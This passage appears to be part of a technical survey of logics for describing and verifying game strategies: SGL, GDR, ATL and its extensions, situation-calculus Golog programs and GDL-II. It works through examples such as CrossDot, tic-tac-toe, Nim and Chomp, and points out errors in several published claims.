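Take CrossDot with four boxes and k = 2. Let α be "player 1 starts in box 2, then fills box 1 if it is empty and box 3 otherwise, or player 2 makes any legal move". J holds if one of these is true:

- the game is at its start;
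- it is player 2's turn and the only mark is a cross in box 2;
- it is player 1's turn and the only marks are a cross in box 2 and one dot;
- player 1 has won.

Each kind of position leads only to the next one on the list, whichever box player 2 chooses, and only the last is terminal. The axioms of CrossDot are enough to prove all three formulas when φ is wins(1). Play under α can't get stuck and the line has only four boxes, so player 1 wins against every opponent. This last step is again an induction outside the logic. Someone also has to find J, just as Zhang and Thielscher had to find the invariant behind their passive defence.

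### Five rules from a search

None of this explains where a program would get its strategies in the first place. Zhang and Thielscher close with a short report of experiments in which ordinary minimax search, with the alpha-beta method for skipping branches that can't matter, easily produced the following rules for mk-games, in order of priority:

1. Take the centre.
2. Win at once if some cell allows it.
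3. Block a line that the opponent could complete on the next turn.
4. Create a threat of one's own.
5. Otherwise take any empty cell, preferring those near the middle.

They write that the rules, combined with the prioritised connectives, give provably winning or loss-preventing strategies for simple mk-games and reasonably good ones for larger boards. They take these results as a sign that a program could discover useful strategies automatically if the strategies didn't have to be perfect. They don't explain how they got from the search results to the rules, or which boards they tried.

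The claim of provable safety is false for the five rules as they stand, because they often allow several moves. In tic-tac-toe, x can follow them and still reach the position above with two threats. Player x takes the centre and o the top left corner. x makes a threat from the top middle, and o blocks at the bottom middle. x makes another threat from the top right corner, and o's block at the bottom left creates both of o's threats. x then loses, although every move followed the rules. The third rule covers only one move ahead, and the fourth doesn't distinguish between a threat that helps x and one that forces o into a better position. A strategy that never loses needs a tie-break that avoids this line, and the list has none for threats.

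## One language for rules, strategies and abilities

ATL can express that a player can force a win, but its formulas cannot describe the winning strategy. SGL can express strategies as formulas but has no operator for what a player can force. Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel (2014), in *GDL Meets ATL*, combined the two in a logic called GDR (Game Description and strategic Reasoning). Its formulas can state the rules of a game, recommend moves and express what a group of players can guarantee. Jiang's (2016) doctoral thesis, *Logics for strategic reasoning and collective decision-making*, extended the logic to simultaneous moves and supplied most of the proofs.

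### Truth at a stage of a complete play

A complete play is a finite sequence of states and moves from the initial state to a terminal one. A GDR formula is true or false at a pair (δ,i), where δ is a complete play and i is a stage of it. The formula does(a) is true at (δ,i) if the next move in δ is a, and ○φ is true if φ is true at (δ,i+1). At the last stage, every does(a) is false and every ○φ is true.

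The two coalition operators correspond to ATL's ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○ and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩□. Jiang and colleagues print them as single and double square brackets around C. In words, they are "C can force φ next" and "C can keep φ true":

```
force(C)φ  is true at (δ,i)  iff  C has a joint strategy σ such that, on every complete
                                  play that reaches the state δ[i] and follows σ from
                                  there, φ holds one stage later
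keep(C)φ   is true at (δ,i)  iff  the same, with φ holding at that stage and every later one
```

GDR can express a forced win even though it has no "eventually" operator. Every complete play ends, so keep(x)(terminal → wins(x)) means that x can force a win. For the empty coalition, keep(∅)φ means that φ holds from now on whatever anyone does. GDR can therefore state that no cell of tic-tac-toe ever holds both marks, which for the first cell is keep(∅)¬(p(x,1,1) ∧ p(o,1,1)). In SGL, one could prove each step of the argument for this claim but not state the claim itself.

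The definitions work only for games that must end. Suppose a player has a move that changes nothing and plans to repeat it forever. No complete play follows this plan, so under the definitions the player can keep any φ true, even a contradiction. Jiang and colleagues state their general principles for all models, which is therefore too broad. The thesis restricts the main ones to finite turn-taking games.

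### Priorities between plays

In GDR, φ ▽ ψ is true at (δ,i) if φ is true there, or if ψ is true there and no complete play that agrees with δ up to stage i makes φ true at stage i. The other connective, φ △ ψ, abbreviates (φ ∧ ψ) ▽ φ. Both are ordinary connectives, so they can appear inside an implication or after a coalition operator.

Zhang and Thielscher's original ▽ worked on sets of moves, and a formula recommended a move only if it held on *every* continuation starting with that move. Jiang and colleagues require the formula to hold only on *some* play that makes the move. The two definitions agree on a rule such as "mark the centre" but differ on rules about later moves. In CrossDot with four boxes and k = 2, ○○○wins(1) recommended no opening under the older definition. In GDR it recommends all four, since after each of them some play gives player 1 a win on the second move, so a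 fallback placed behind it with ▽ would never apply.

This makes defensive rules hard to write. Jiang's thesis gives tic-tac-toe strategies for both players, each with a blocking rule that in effect says that, for some cell, the player marks it now, the opponent marks the same cell next, and the opponent then wins. Nobody can mark a full cell, so the rule is false on every play and ▽ always skips it. The strategy for x is, in order of priority, to take the centre, win at once, block, take a corner, and take any cell, with the lowest cell breaking ties. This strategy can lose, although Jiang claims that it never does. After x takes the centre, o can take (1,1), x takes (1,3), o takes (3,1) to block, x takes the last corner, and o completes the left column.

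The coalition operators allow a repair:

safe = ○(terminal ∨ ¬force(o)wins(o)).

After a safe move, the game is over or o cannot win immediately. Whether this holds depends only on the resulting position, so checking "some play" gives the same answer as checking "every play". If "safe △ take a corner" replaces the blocking and corner rules, x never loses.

GDR can also express the advice to win if possible and otherwise avoid losing, which GDL could not:

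○keep(x)(terminal → wins(x)) ▽ ○keep(x)(terminal → ¬wins(o)).

It recommends moves that preserve a forced win, and if there are none, moves that preserve at least a draw. Jiang offers a version without the circles to express that x prefers a winning strategy to one that merely avoids losing. But in that version both halves depend only on the current position, so ▽ means no more than "or".

Playing by this formula requires solving the game. Van Benthem, in *Reasoning About Strategies*, describes a similar all-purpose strategy, "be successful". He proves that it always works, but calls this a triviality result. In his view, most strategies are useful because they test only the present or the past.

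### Three principles for keeping a property true

Jiang and colleagues adapted three principles from van Benthem's logic of two-player games to any number of players. Here N is the set of all players, and b ranges over the players other than a. Only one player moves at a time, so force(N)φ means that some move leads to φ and force(∅)φ means that every move does.

```
Recursion    keep(a)φ  ↔  φ ∧ ( terminal
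                              ∨ (turn(a) ∧ force(N) keep(a)φ)
                              ∨ for some b: (turn(b) ∧ force(∅) keep(a)φ) )

Invariance   φ ∧ keep(∅)( (turn(a) ∧ φ → force(N)φ)
                        ∧ for every b: (turn(b) ∧ φ → force(∅)φ) )  →  keep(a)φ

Joining      keep(C)φ ∧ keep(D)ψ  →  keep(C ∪ D)(φ ∧ ψ)     if C and D share no player
```

A recursive definition expresses a guarantee about the whole game in terms of the current position and the next move. Player *a* can keep φ true if φ is true now and one of three things holds: the game is over, *a* has a move after which *a* can still keep φ true, or it is another player's turn and *a* can still keep φ true whatever move that player makes.

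In recursion and invariance, φ must not contain ○ or does, so that its truth depends only on the position. Otherwise recursion could fail. For example, suppose φ means that player a is not taking a corner. If a is about to take a corner but is still able to avoid corners for the whole game, then keep(a)φ is true while φ is false on that play.

Invariance gives a sufficient condition for a guarantee, and the list of positions J from the SGL proof for four-box CrossDot meets it. From every listed position where player 1 is to move, some move leads to another listed position, and where player 2 is to move, every move does. Player 1 can therefore keep the game within J, where the only terminal positions are wins for player 1. The last step of the SGL proof needed an induction outside the logic, and the invariance principle expresses that induction in one formula. But GDR has no axioms or inference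 rules, so Jiang proves the principle by ordinary mathematics, as a fact about GDR's models.

Joining holds because groups with no members in common can follow their strategies at the same time. A player in both groups might need one move for φ and a different one for ψ. The principle also implies that two opponents cannot both force a win.

### Weak determinacy

Suppose players a and b take turns in a finite game, and let W stand for terminal → wins(a). Weak determinacy is the formula

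keep(a)W ∨ keep(b)¬keep(a)W.

Either a can force a win, or b can keep the game from ever reaching a position where a can force one. To derive this, suppose that the game isn't over and a cannot force a win.

- If it is a's turn, no move leads to a position where a can force a win. Otherwise, by recursion, a could force a win already.
- If it is b's turn, at least one move leads to a position where a still cannot force a win. If every move gave a a forced win, then a would have one now, again by recursion.

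These are the two conditions that invariance requires for player b and the property ¬keep(a)W, so b can keep that property true until the game ends. In a terminal position, ¬keep(a)W means that a has not won, so b can prevent a from winning.

The word "weak" matters for infinite games, which van Benthem also considers. In these games, even if b keeps a away from every position where a can force a win, a may still win through the infinite play as a whole. He shows that this cannot happen if every win by a is settled after finitely many moves. From this he derives the Gale–Stewart theorem, a classical result that one of the players can force a win in such games.

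### A tie that nobody can force

Jiang and colleagues present Zermelo's theorem as a consequence of the three principles, for games that end in a win, a loss or a tie:

```
keep(a)(terminal → wins(a))  ∨  keep(b)(terminal → wins(b))
∨  keep(a)(terminal → Tie)   ∨  keep(b)(terminal → Tie)
```

Here Tie means that neither player has won. The formula is false in some games because its last two parts require a player to force *exactly* a tie. For example, suppose player a first chooses L or R. R ends the game with a win for b. After L, player b ends the game by choosing either a tie or a win for a.

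| Claim | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| a can force a win | after L, b chooses the tie |
| b can force a win | a chooses L |
| a can force a tie | after L, b lets a win, and after R, b has won |
| b can force a tie | a chooses R |

A guarantee has to hold even if player b plays badly and lets player a win. The thesis changes the last part to require that both players can force a tie, which is stronger and also fails in the same game. Its proof assumes that a player who can avoid losing can force a win or force a tie. In the game above, player a can avoid losing by choosing L but cannot force a win or a tie.

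The standard form of the theorem asks only that both players can avoid defeat:

```
keep(a)(terminal → wins(a))  ∨  keep(b)(terminal → wins(b))
∨  ( keep(a)(terminal → ¬wins(b))  ∧  keep(b)(terminal → ¬wins(a)) )
```

This follows from applying weak determinacy to each player. If player a cannot force a win, player b can prevent it, and vice versa. In the example, the third part is true because a can choose L and b can answer with the tie.

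### Three in a row on a 5 by 5 board

To show how a formula can describe a winning strategy, Jiang and colleagues take the mk-game with m = 5 and k = 3. Player x follows four rules in order of priority:

1. Mark the centre.
2. Win at once if some cell allows it.
3. Mark an empty cell next to one of your own marks, counting all eight neighbours.
4. Mark any empty cell.

As a formula, this is centre ▽ attack ▽ next ▽ any. A long △ list then leaves only the lowest recommended cell, counting along the rows from (1,1) to (5,5). Because △ now takes two formulas, the list needs brackets, which must group it from the left, as the thesis specifies. As in CrossDot, the tie-break would fail if the tail of the list were grouped first. With x in (3,3) and o in (5,5), the tail on its own recommends (1,1), which isn't next to the centre, so all eight neighbours of the centre would remain recommended.

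The 2014 paper states that this strategy wins for the first player without printing a proof. It can be checked by hand. After x marks (3,3), o has 24 replies:

| o's first reply | x's second move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | (2,3), which threatens (1,3) and (4,3) | x wins on the third move |
| (1,1) or (4,4) | (2,2), which threatens the other of these two cells | o can block |
| any other cell | (2,2), which threatens (1,1) and (4,4) | x wins on the third move |

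If o blocks, the position is the same whether o started with (1,1) or (4,4). The lowest empty neighbour is now (1,2), and with (2,2) it threatens (3,2). After o blocks there, x marks (1,3):

```
o x x * ·
· x * · ·
* o x · ·
· · · o ·
· · · · ·
```

Any cell marked * now wins for x. Player o has no winning move and can fill only one of these cells, so x wins on the fifth move. If o fails to block earlier, x wins sooner by rule 2. Player x never needs rule 4.

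In the thesis, rule 3 counts only the four neighbours that share a side, and under this rule x wins by the fourth move. The proof there gives (3,4) as the only reply that delays the win. The replies that delay it are actually (1,3) and (4,3), but the result still holds.

To state that the strategy wins, Jiang and colleagues discard all plays on which x departs from the formula S and check that x wins every play that remains. They do this outside the logic, because keep(x)(terminal → wins(x)) means only that *some* strategy wins and GDR has no operator for "if x follows S". With a suitable invariant J, however, one can write most of the claim as a formula,

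keep(∅)( J ∧ (turn(x) → S) → ○J ),

and add that J holds at the start and that every terminal position in J is a win for x.

For most mk-games nobody has such a short list of rules, but a standard argument called strategy stealing shows that the second player can never force a win. Suppose o had a winning strategy. Then x could mark an arbitrary cell and follow o's strategy as if x were the second player. If the strategy called for a cell that x had already marked, x could mark another arbitrary cell instead. An extra mark never hurts in these games, so x would win as well, which is impossible.

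By weak determinacy, x can therefore always avoid losing. The argument doesn't include a strategy for doing so. It also relies on the fact that extra marks do no harm, which is specific to such games and doesn't follow from the three principles.

### The translation to ATL* and the cost of checking

Jiang's 2015 summary of the doctoral project describes a program that would start from simple rules, perhaps written by people, combine them into more complex strategies and use model checking to verify whether the result wins. The amount of computation needed to check GDR formulas matters for such a program.

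Jiang and colleagues bound it by translating GDR into ATL*, an extension of ATL in which temporal operators no longer have to come directly after a coalition operator. As in Ruan's translation, done(a) records the last move and z⊥ marks the extra state that follows the end of the game. With φ* for the translation of φ:

| GDR | ATL* |
|---|---|
| does(a) | ○done(a) |
| ○φ | ○(¬z⊥ → φ*) |
| φ ▽ ψ | φ* ∨ (⟨⟨⟩⟩¬φ* ∧ ψ*) |
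| force(C)φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○(¬z⊥ → φ*) |
| keep(C)φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩□(¬z⊥ → φ*) |

ATL is not enough for the ▽ row, because φ may contain several nested ○s, which ATL doesn't allow after ⟨⟨⟩⟩ without further coalition operators.

Jiang's thesis places GDR model checking in PSPACE, so it takes at most singly exponential time. A GDR strategy assigns one move to each state, and model checking ATL* with strategies of this kind is PSPACE-complete. Jiang and colleagues had earlier given a doubly exponential upper bound, based on the result that model checking ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete when strategies may depend on the whole history of play.

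The translation has two weak points. It labels states with the last move, but several moves can lead to the same state. A board with crosses in (1,1) and (2,2) looks the same whichever x marked last, so the label cannot be right for both plays. Ruan avoided this by building the model as a tree. The translation can also be enormous. Jiang describes its size as polynomial, but translating each △ makes three copies of the formula on its left, and the 5 by 5 strategy ends with 25 of them. Written out in full, it would contain the four rules 3²⁵ times, or about 850 billion times. To avoid this, a model checker would have to store each repeated part only once.

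A direct argument that avoids the translation suggests that even PSPACE is too high an upper bound. To test force(C)φ or keep(C)φ, an algorithm can guess a strategy for C, which is a list with one move per state, and then search for a play that refutes it. Only a short part of that play matters, because φ depends on only as many stages ahead as it has nested ○s. Two rounds of guessing per operator would place the problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a family of complexity classes inside PSPACE that most theorists believe to be smaller. Neither work proves a lower bound.

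All these bounds assume a model that lists every state. This is practical for tic-tac-toe, but a 15 by 15 Gomoku board has more than 10¹⁰⁷ possible arrangements of marks and blanks.

### Naming actions and strategies inside ATL

Other logics attach a strategy to the coalition operator, which GDR cannot do. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2005) extended ATL with an operator for "if player i committed to strategy σ, φ would be true". To evaluate it, one removes i's moves that conflict with σ and checks φ in the game that remains, much as SGL restricts a game to a strategy. A later logic, ATL with Explicit Strategies, instead puts the names of strategies into the coalition operators.

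Herzig, Lorini and Walther, in *Reasoning about actions meets strategic logics*, chose a smaller commitment, to a single action at the current step. In their logic, ATLEA, the formula

⟨⟨x⟩⟩{x ↦ mark(2,1)} ◇winₓ

means that x can mark (2,1) now and go on to force a win. Ruan and colleagues needed two nested coalition operators and a memory fact to put this question to MOCHA. ATLEA can also express that an action is available, since ⟨⟨x⟩⟩{x ↦ a}○true holds exactly if x can perform a. These additions do not raise the complexity of deciding whether a formula has a model, which is EXPTIME-complete, as in ATL.

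Whether strategies can use memory affects the truth of some ATLEA formulas, but not of any plain ATL formula. Suppose a single agent is in a state s where p is true. Action a leaves the state unchanged, and another action leads to a state where p is false. If a strategy assigns one action to each state, an agent who performs a in s must do so every time and never leaves. An agent with memory can perform a once and then take the other action. So ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩{agent ↦ a}◇¬p is false in s for the first kind of strategy and true for the second.

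Jiang objects that in logics with named strategies, the names have no internal structure. A formula can contain σ but cannot show that σ means "take the centre, then win if possible", so it doesn't help in designing a strategy. *The Alternating-Time μ-Calculus With Disjunctive Explicit Strategies* (2023) has since relaxed this limitation slightly by allowing a commitment to one of several named strategies. GDR, by contrast, can build σ from simple rules but cannot put it into a coalition operator.

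## Strategies as programs in the situation calculus

When three or more marks are needed to win, the passive defence never loses, however long the line is. But Zhang and Thielscher had to prove this outside their language, because each of its formulas covers only one board size. First-order logic can quantify over boxes, so a single formula can cover all lengths. Two papers from the 2016 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence use this approach. Xiong and Liu write strategies as short programs in *Strategy Representation and Reasoning in the Situation Calculus*. *Situation Calculus Game Structures and GDL*, by De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce, translates GDL into a situation calculus theory.

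### One theory for every length of line

In the situation calculus, into which the 2014 paper translated ▽ and △, a situation is a whole history of actions, and Do(a,s) extends the history s by a. Two orders of filling the same boxes lead to two situations in which the same facts hold. A description of a game, called a basic action theory, fixes what is true in s₀, when each action is possible (Poss) and how each action changes each fact. For CrossDot, with the usual axioms for the natural numbers, this is enough:

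```
¬mark(i,j,s₀),   turn(1,s₀),   ¬turn(2,s₀)
Poss(fill(i,j),s)  ↔  turn(i,s) ∧ 1 ≤ j ≤ m ∧ ¬mark(1,j,s) ∧ ¬mark(2,j,s) ∧ ¬over(s)
mark(i,j,Do(a,s))  ↔  a = fill(i,j) ∨ mark(i,j,s)
turn(i,Do(a,s))    ↔  ¬turn(i,s)
wins(i,s)          ↔  ∃j ( 1 ≤ j ∧ j+k−1 ≤ m ∧ ∀l ( j ≤ l < j+k → mark(i,l,s) ) )
over(s)            ↔  wins(1,s) ∨ wins(2,s) ∨ ∀j ( 1 ≤ j ≤ m → mark(1,j,s) ∨ mark(2,j,s) )
```

The axioms do not fix the values of the constants m and k, so anything that follows from the axioms is true for every line and every winning length.

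Every basic action theory also contains an induction axiom, by which a property holds of all situations if it holds of s₀ and holds of Do(a,s) whenever it holds of s. With this axiom the logic can prove that no cell ever holds two marks, which SGL could not prove. Using the invariant as the property, it can also prove that passive_defence never loses for k above 2, without fixing m.

In both 2016 papers, all players move at once, as in GDL, so a situation is a sequence of joint moves. The axioms above omit the waiting player's `noop` for brevity.

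### A winning program for any m

Xiong and Liu build their programs from Golog, a programming language based on the situation calculus. They use four constructs:

| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ? ; a | if φ holds now, do a |
| a ; φ? | do a if φ is then sure to hold |
| δ₁ \| δ₂ | follow either program |
| πx.δ(x) | follow δ for some value of x |

A strategy g, which is a function from situations to actions, follows δ if g picks one of the moves that δ allows wherever δ allows any. Elsewhere g is free. "By following δ, player 1 forces a win" then becomes

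A program δ guarantees a win for player 1 if every legal strategy g₁ that follows δ, played against any legal strategy g₂ of player 2, leads to a situation s in which player 1 wins: ∀g₁ ∀g₂ ( g₁ and g₂ are legal, and g₁ follows δ → ∃s ( s arises from g₁ and g₂, and wins(1,s) ) ).

A strategy is legal if it chooses a possible move whenever the player has one. Xiong and Liu omit this condition from their definition, and without it no program wins, because an opponent could stop the game with an impossible move. Replacing the last part with ∀s ( s arises from g₁ and g₂ → ¬wins(2,s) ) expresses "player 1 never loses". Unlike in ATL, the program δ appears in the formula, and the claim covers every strategy that follows δ.

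Take CrossDot with k = 2 and any m of at least 3, and let player 1 follow

```
δ  =    the line is empty? ; fill(1,2)
      | box 2 holds a cross and box 1 is empty? ; fill(1,1)
      | box 2 holds a cross and box 1 holds a dot? ; fill(1,3)
```

This is the plan that won on four boxes. After one cross and one dot, there is no pair and at least one box is still empty, so the game can't end before player 1's second cross. If player 2 leaves box 1 free, the second line completes the pair there. Otherwise the third line completes it in box 3, which exists because m ≥ 3.

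Every step follows from the axioms and assumes nothing about m except that m ≥ 3. The proof also works for a line with no right-hand end. Xiong and Liu prove that for a program whose tests never succeed together, such as this one, a strategy follows δ₁ | δ₂ if and only if it follows both δ₁ and δ₂. A designer can therefore read the program's lines as separate rules that all apply.

The construct a ; φ? can pack the whole solution of a game into one line. In Nim, two players take turns removing chips from one of three piles, and whoever takes the last chip wins. The nim-sum of the piles is the result of adding their sizes in binary without carrying. Xiong and Liu's program is

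πk,j. take(k,j) ; nim-sum = 0?

The strategy is to take k chips from pile j if that makes the nim-sum zero. With piles of 5, 7 and 9, the player takes 7 chips from the third pile, leaving 5, 7 and 2. Any move from a nim-sum of zero makes it nonzero, and some move can always restore zero, so whoever first reaches zero wins by following the strategy, however large the piles are. The first player can therefore force a win if the nim-sum starts nonzero, and the second player can if it starts at zero. The paper's two formal claims have these cases reversed.

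Because strategies are objects in this logic, a formula can also compare them, for example to express that player 1 has two winning strategies with different first moves. This is true in CrossDot when k = 2 and m ≥ 4. Xiong and Liu prove that strategy logic, which has variables for strategies but no way to compare the moves they choose, cannot express this property.

### Sequences and loops

Xiong and Liu leave out Golog's sequences and loops. They follow van Benthem, who argues that a strategy prescribes one move at a time, so that a sequence makes sense only for a player with several turns in a row. De Giacomo and colleagues keep both constructs. In their games every player acts at every step, so a player always has several turns in a row, even if some of them consist of waiting:

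fill(1,2) ; noop ; ( box 1 is empty? ; fill(1,1) | box 1 is full? ; fill(1,3) )

This program doesn't need to test how far the game has progressed, because the theory stores the rest of each player's program as one more fact, and each move shortens it. This works only if a player's move determines what remains of the program. The program a ; (b | c) meets this condition, since a always leaves b | c, but (a ; b) | (a ; c) does not, since a could leave either b or c.

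The moves that the program allows now replace the player's legal moves, much as SGL restricts a game to a strategy. To check that the program forces φ, one checks that φ comes about in the restricted game whatever anybody does. One must also check that every move the program allows is legal in the original game, and that the player never runs out of moves before the end. De Giacomo and colleagues leave a method for checking legality to future work.

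Their main example has two guards chasing a runaway on a 5 by 5 grid, with everyone moving at the same time. The runaway escapes by reaching a free corner, and loses by landing on a guard's square or swapping squares with a guard. Until the game is over, the runaway's program repeatedly allows staying, leaving through a corner, or stepping in any direction meant to be safe from capture, without choosing among these moves. But its test for safe directions excludes only swaps, so a guard can still step onto the same empty square as the runaway, or onto a runaway who stays put.

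### Translating GDL

De Giacomo and colleagues represent a step of the game by a single action, tick(m₁, …, mₙ), whose arguments are the moves of the n players. The action is possible if each mᵢ is legal for player i. Like Ruan, they use completion to turn the `next` rules for a fact into one formula. For crosses in tic-tac-toe, the result is

cell(r,c,x,Do(t,s)) ↔ ( cell(r,c,b,s) ∧ ∃m₂ t = tick(mark(r,c),m₂) ) ∨ cell(r,c,x,s).

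Unlike in Ruan's version, the variables r and c stay, and the formula has the same length for a board of any size.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the translated theory has only one model, and that this model is bisimilar to the game's state transition model. That is, one can pair their states so that paired states have the same facts and every step from one has a matching step from the other. They conclude that the same formulas about what players can force are true in both. This conclusion is correct, but bisimilarity in this sense isn't enough to justify it. Suppose player 1 picks the next state in one game, and player 2 picks it from the same options in another. The two games are bisimilar, but player 1 can force different things in them. The conclusion holds because the translation also preserves the joint moves, so the same combination of moves leads to paired states.

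The theorem excludes GDL descriptions in which an auxiliary predicate is defined in terms of itself, directly or through other predicates. First-order formulas about a state cannot in general express such definitions, a typical example being the definition of when a chain of stones connects two sides of a board. The restriction is stricter than Ruan's, which concerned single facts after the removal of variables. The rule "X is greater than Y if X is the successor of some Z that is greater than Y" satisfies Ruan's restriction because no fact about two particular numbers depends on itself, but the theorem excludes it because the predicate "greater than" is defined in terms of itself. For games with finitely many states, the translation could in principle cover all of GDL, but it could no longer be done rule by rule.

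In return, the theories can describe games that GDL does not cover, with infinitely many objects and matches that never end. Xiong and Liu's version of Poss applies to the joint move as a whole, whereas GDL defines legality separately for each player. Their version can therefore also express that either of two robots may walk through a narrow door, but not both at once.

### Winning as a fixpoint

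To express guarantees in such games, De Giacomo and colleagues use a first-order version of the alternating-time μ-calculus, a logic that generalises ATL. It keeps ATL's ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○φ as its basic formula, and everything else comes from fixpoints:

```
C can bring φ about:     μZ. ( φ ∨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○Z )     the smallest Z that satisfies Z = φ ∨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○Z
C can keep φ true:       νZ. ( φ ∧ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○Z )     the largest Z that satisfies Z = φ ∧ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○Z
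```

The requirements on proper games can be written in this form, but some of the published formulas are too weak. The formula for playability, νZ.(terminal ∨ ⟨⟨All⟩⟩○Z), is true if even one way of playing avoids getting stuck. The formula for termination has the same fault, and replacing All with the empty coalition fixes both. The formula for strong winnability requires only that no other player scores more, so a draw counts as a win and tic-tac-toe would be strongly winnable for both players.

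One can compute the smallest Z in stages. Z₀ is φ, and Zₙ₊₁ is φ ∨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○Zₙ, which holds where C can bring about φ within n+1 steps. Regression, which removes references to the next state, turns each stage into an ordinary first-order formula about the current position. For player 1 in CrossDot with k = 2, Z₁ covers the positions where player 1 has won or can complete a pair immediately. Z₃ contains the empty line for every m ≥ 3. Three rounds of rewriting therefore prove that player 1 can force a win on all these lines, without anyone supplying the program δ.

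This works because the win takes three moves whatever the length. In Chomp, Xiong and Liu's first example, the number of moves varies. Cookies lie on a grid, and the top left one is poisoned. On each turn, a player eats one cookie and every cookie below it, to its right, or both. Whoever eats the poisoned cookie loses. On a square board with more than one cookie, player 1 wins by first eating the cookie diagonally next to the poisoned one. This leaves one row and one column of equal length, and player 1 then copies in one whatever player 2 does in the other.

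Player 2 can prolong this game by eating one cookie at a time, so larger squares need more stages and no finite stage covers them all. On an infinite square board, player 2 can set the game to any length with their first bite, so the starting position is in none of the stages Z₀, Z₁, Z₂, …, and the computation has to continue past all of them. A proof by induction with the copying program avoids this problem. Xiong and Liu note that player 1 has a winning strategy on rectangular boards in general, but that nobody had been able to describe one that works for all of them.

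### When checking stays decidable

In general, no algorithm can decide whether such a theory implies such a formula. De Giacomo and colleagues identify two conditions under which one can:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The game has finitely many objects | CrossDot with a fixed m |
| Objects may be infinite in number, but a fixed bound limits how many facts hold at once | a repair shop with room for k items |

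In the repair shop, one player delivers items, one repairs them and one ships them, and the supply of different items is unlimited. The shop must refuse deliveries when it is full, and the theory must keep no facts about an item after it is shipped. With these limits, two situations that differ only in which items are in the shop behave alike, so a finite model with one state for each group of such situations can replace the infinite one. Both results also hold if Golog programs without recursive procedures define the players' legal moves.

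Xiong and Liu prove a similar result for formulas that quantify over strategies, but they also require that each player have a bounded number of possible actions in each situation. The repair shop violates this condition because any of infinitely many items may arrive next.

CrossDot with m left open meets none of these conditions, because the theory covers lines of every length and no single bound fits them all. For such theories, one can only run the staged computation, which may never finish, or try to find a proof. *Abstraction of Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Lesperance, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that can help in some cases. It verifies a property on a simpler, more abstract game and carries the result over to the detailed one, assuming that players can always complete the abstract moves they begin.

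### Is a strategy a program?

The idea of strategies as programs is older than these papers. Propositional dynamic logic (PDL) builds programs from basic actions with tests, choices, sequences and repetition, and its formulas describe what holds after a program runs. As Zhang and Thielscher describe it, van Benthem's temporal forcing logic has a formula `[σ,i]φ`, meaning that player i forces φ by playing σ against any play of the others, where σ may be any PDL program. Ramanujam and Simon made a similar proposal. PDL lacks quantifiers, so "fill an empty box next to one of your marks" needs a separate program for each m, while πj covers all boxes of all lines.

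Zhang and Thielscher object to treating strategies as programs. They grant that the two are close, but argue that "a strategy has essential differences from a program". They see a strategy as a rough idea that players refine by ranking it against others, whereas program constructs mostly determine the order of events.

Programs can also leave a player's choice open. In Xiong and Liu's four-construct language, a program also amounts to a set of pairs of a situation and a move. It may allow several moves in a situation or none, and where it allows none, a player who follows it is free to choose. Xiong and Liu (2016) give an example in *Strategy Representation and Reasoning for Incomplete Information Concurrent Games in the Situation Calculus*. Two cars approach each other on a four-lane road, and neither driver can see the other. If one car follows the program "always use lane 1 or 2" and the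 other follows "always use lane 3 or 4", the cars can never collide, even though each driver has two choices at every step.

The same paper adds ▽ and △ to the program constructs, next to sequences and loops, which seems to answer the rest of the objection. But ▽ changes its meaning there. If the program on its left can take a first step, the players commit to that program and drop the other for good. Suppose player 1 in CrossDot follows

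( fill(1,2) ; noop ; fill(1,1) ) ▽ ( fill(1,2) ; noop ; fill(1,3) ).

The left program can start, so the right one is discarded. If player 2 then fills box 1, player 1's program is stuck, although filling box 3 would win. Zhang and Thielscher's ▽ applies the ranking again in every state, so it would switch to box 3. A programmer can get the same behaviour by ranking single moves inside a loop, as in "until the game is over, do r₁ ▽ r₂". The printed rule for executing △ is missing a quantifier, so as written r₁ △ r₂ allows every move that r₁ allows.

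## Players who see only part of the game

GDL cannot describe a game in which players can't see their opponents' marks, because its players learn each other's moves immediately. Its extension GDL-II can. But when players see different things, the old definition of a guarantee no longer works, because a function from states to moves may win every play and still be of no use to a player who doesn't know which state the game is in. For example, a player who can't see the opponent's marks can't follow the advice "block the line that the opponent could complete next".

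### Two new keywords

GDL-II adds two words to the eight of GDL:

| Keyword | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `random` | a role that chooses among its legal moves with equal probability |
| `sees(P,X)` | P learns X when the players make this step's moves |

Players no longer learn each other's moves by default. Each of them learns only what the `sees` rules yield. Three rules, adapted from Schiffel and Thielscher, deal a card face down:

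```
legal(random, give(Player,Card)) :- undealt(Card), role(Player), distinct(Player,random).
next(hand(Player,Card))          :- does(random, give(Player,Card)).
sees(Player, Card)               :- does(random, give(Player,Card)).
```

Only the player who receives the card sees it. To deal it face up, one would replace the last rule with `sees(Q, shown(Player,Card)) :- does(random, give(Player,Card)), role(Q)`, so that every role Q sees it.

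Their version of tic-tac-toe with hidden marks, Krieg-Tictactoe, needs even less. On their turn, players may try any cell they have not already tried. If the opponent's mark is already there, the move fails and the same player tries again. The only thing a player ever sees is the message `yourmove`, and a player who doesn't see it knows that it is the opponent's turn.

### Histories that look alike

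A history is a sequence of joint moves from the initial state, together with the states they lead to. Two histories look alike to a player if they have the same length and the player made the same moves and saw the same things at every step. This determines what players know:

Player i knows φ after a history h, written Kᵢφ, if φ is true after every history that looks like h to i.

For each player, looking alike is an equivalence relation on histories, so whatever a player knows is true, and players know what they know and what they don't. A fact φ is common knowledge after a history h, written Cφ, if it holds after every history that can be reached from h by a chain in which each history looks the same as the next to at least one player. Then everybody knows φ, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

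The condition on length means that players can count steps, and from the count they can sometimes infer what an opponent has learned. Suppose x opens Krieg-Tictactoe with a mark in the centre, and o's first attempt is also the centre. The attempt fails, o tries another cell, and x sees `yourmove` one step later than usual, so x knows that o has found the mark in the centre.

The definition also assumes that players never forget. Schiffel and Thielscher point out that memory is a property of the player, not the game, because the rules determine only what a player sees. Kᵢφ therefore means that a perfect reasoner in i's place could conclude φ.

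Such rules can produce any pattern of knowledge that a finite model of this kind can represent, as Ruan and Thielscher show in *Logical-Epistemic Foundations of General Game Descriptions* (2014). This takes only one random move, in which the random player picks one of the possible situations and each player sees a token that names the group of situations that look alike to them.

### A winning move that the player cannot find

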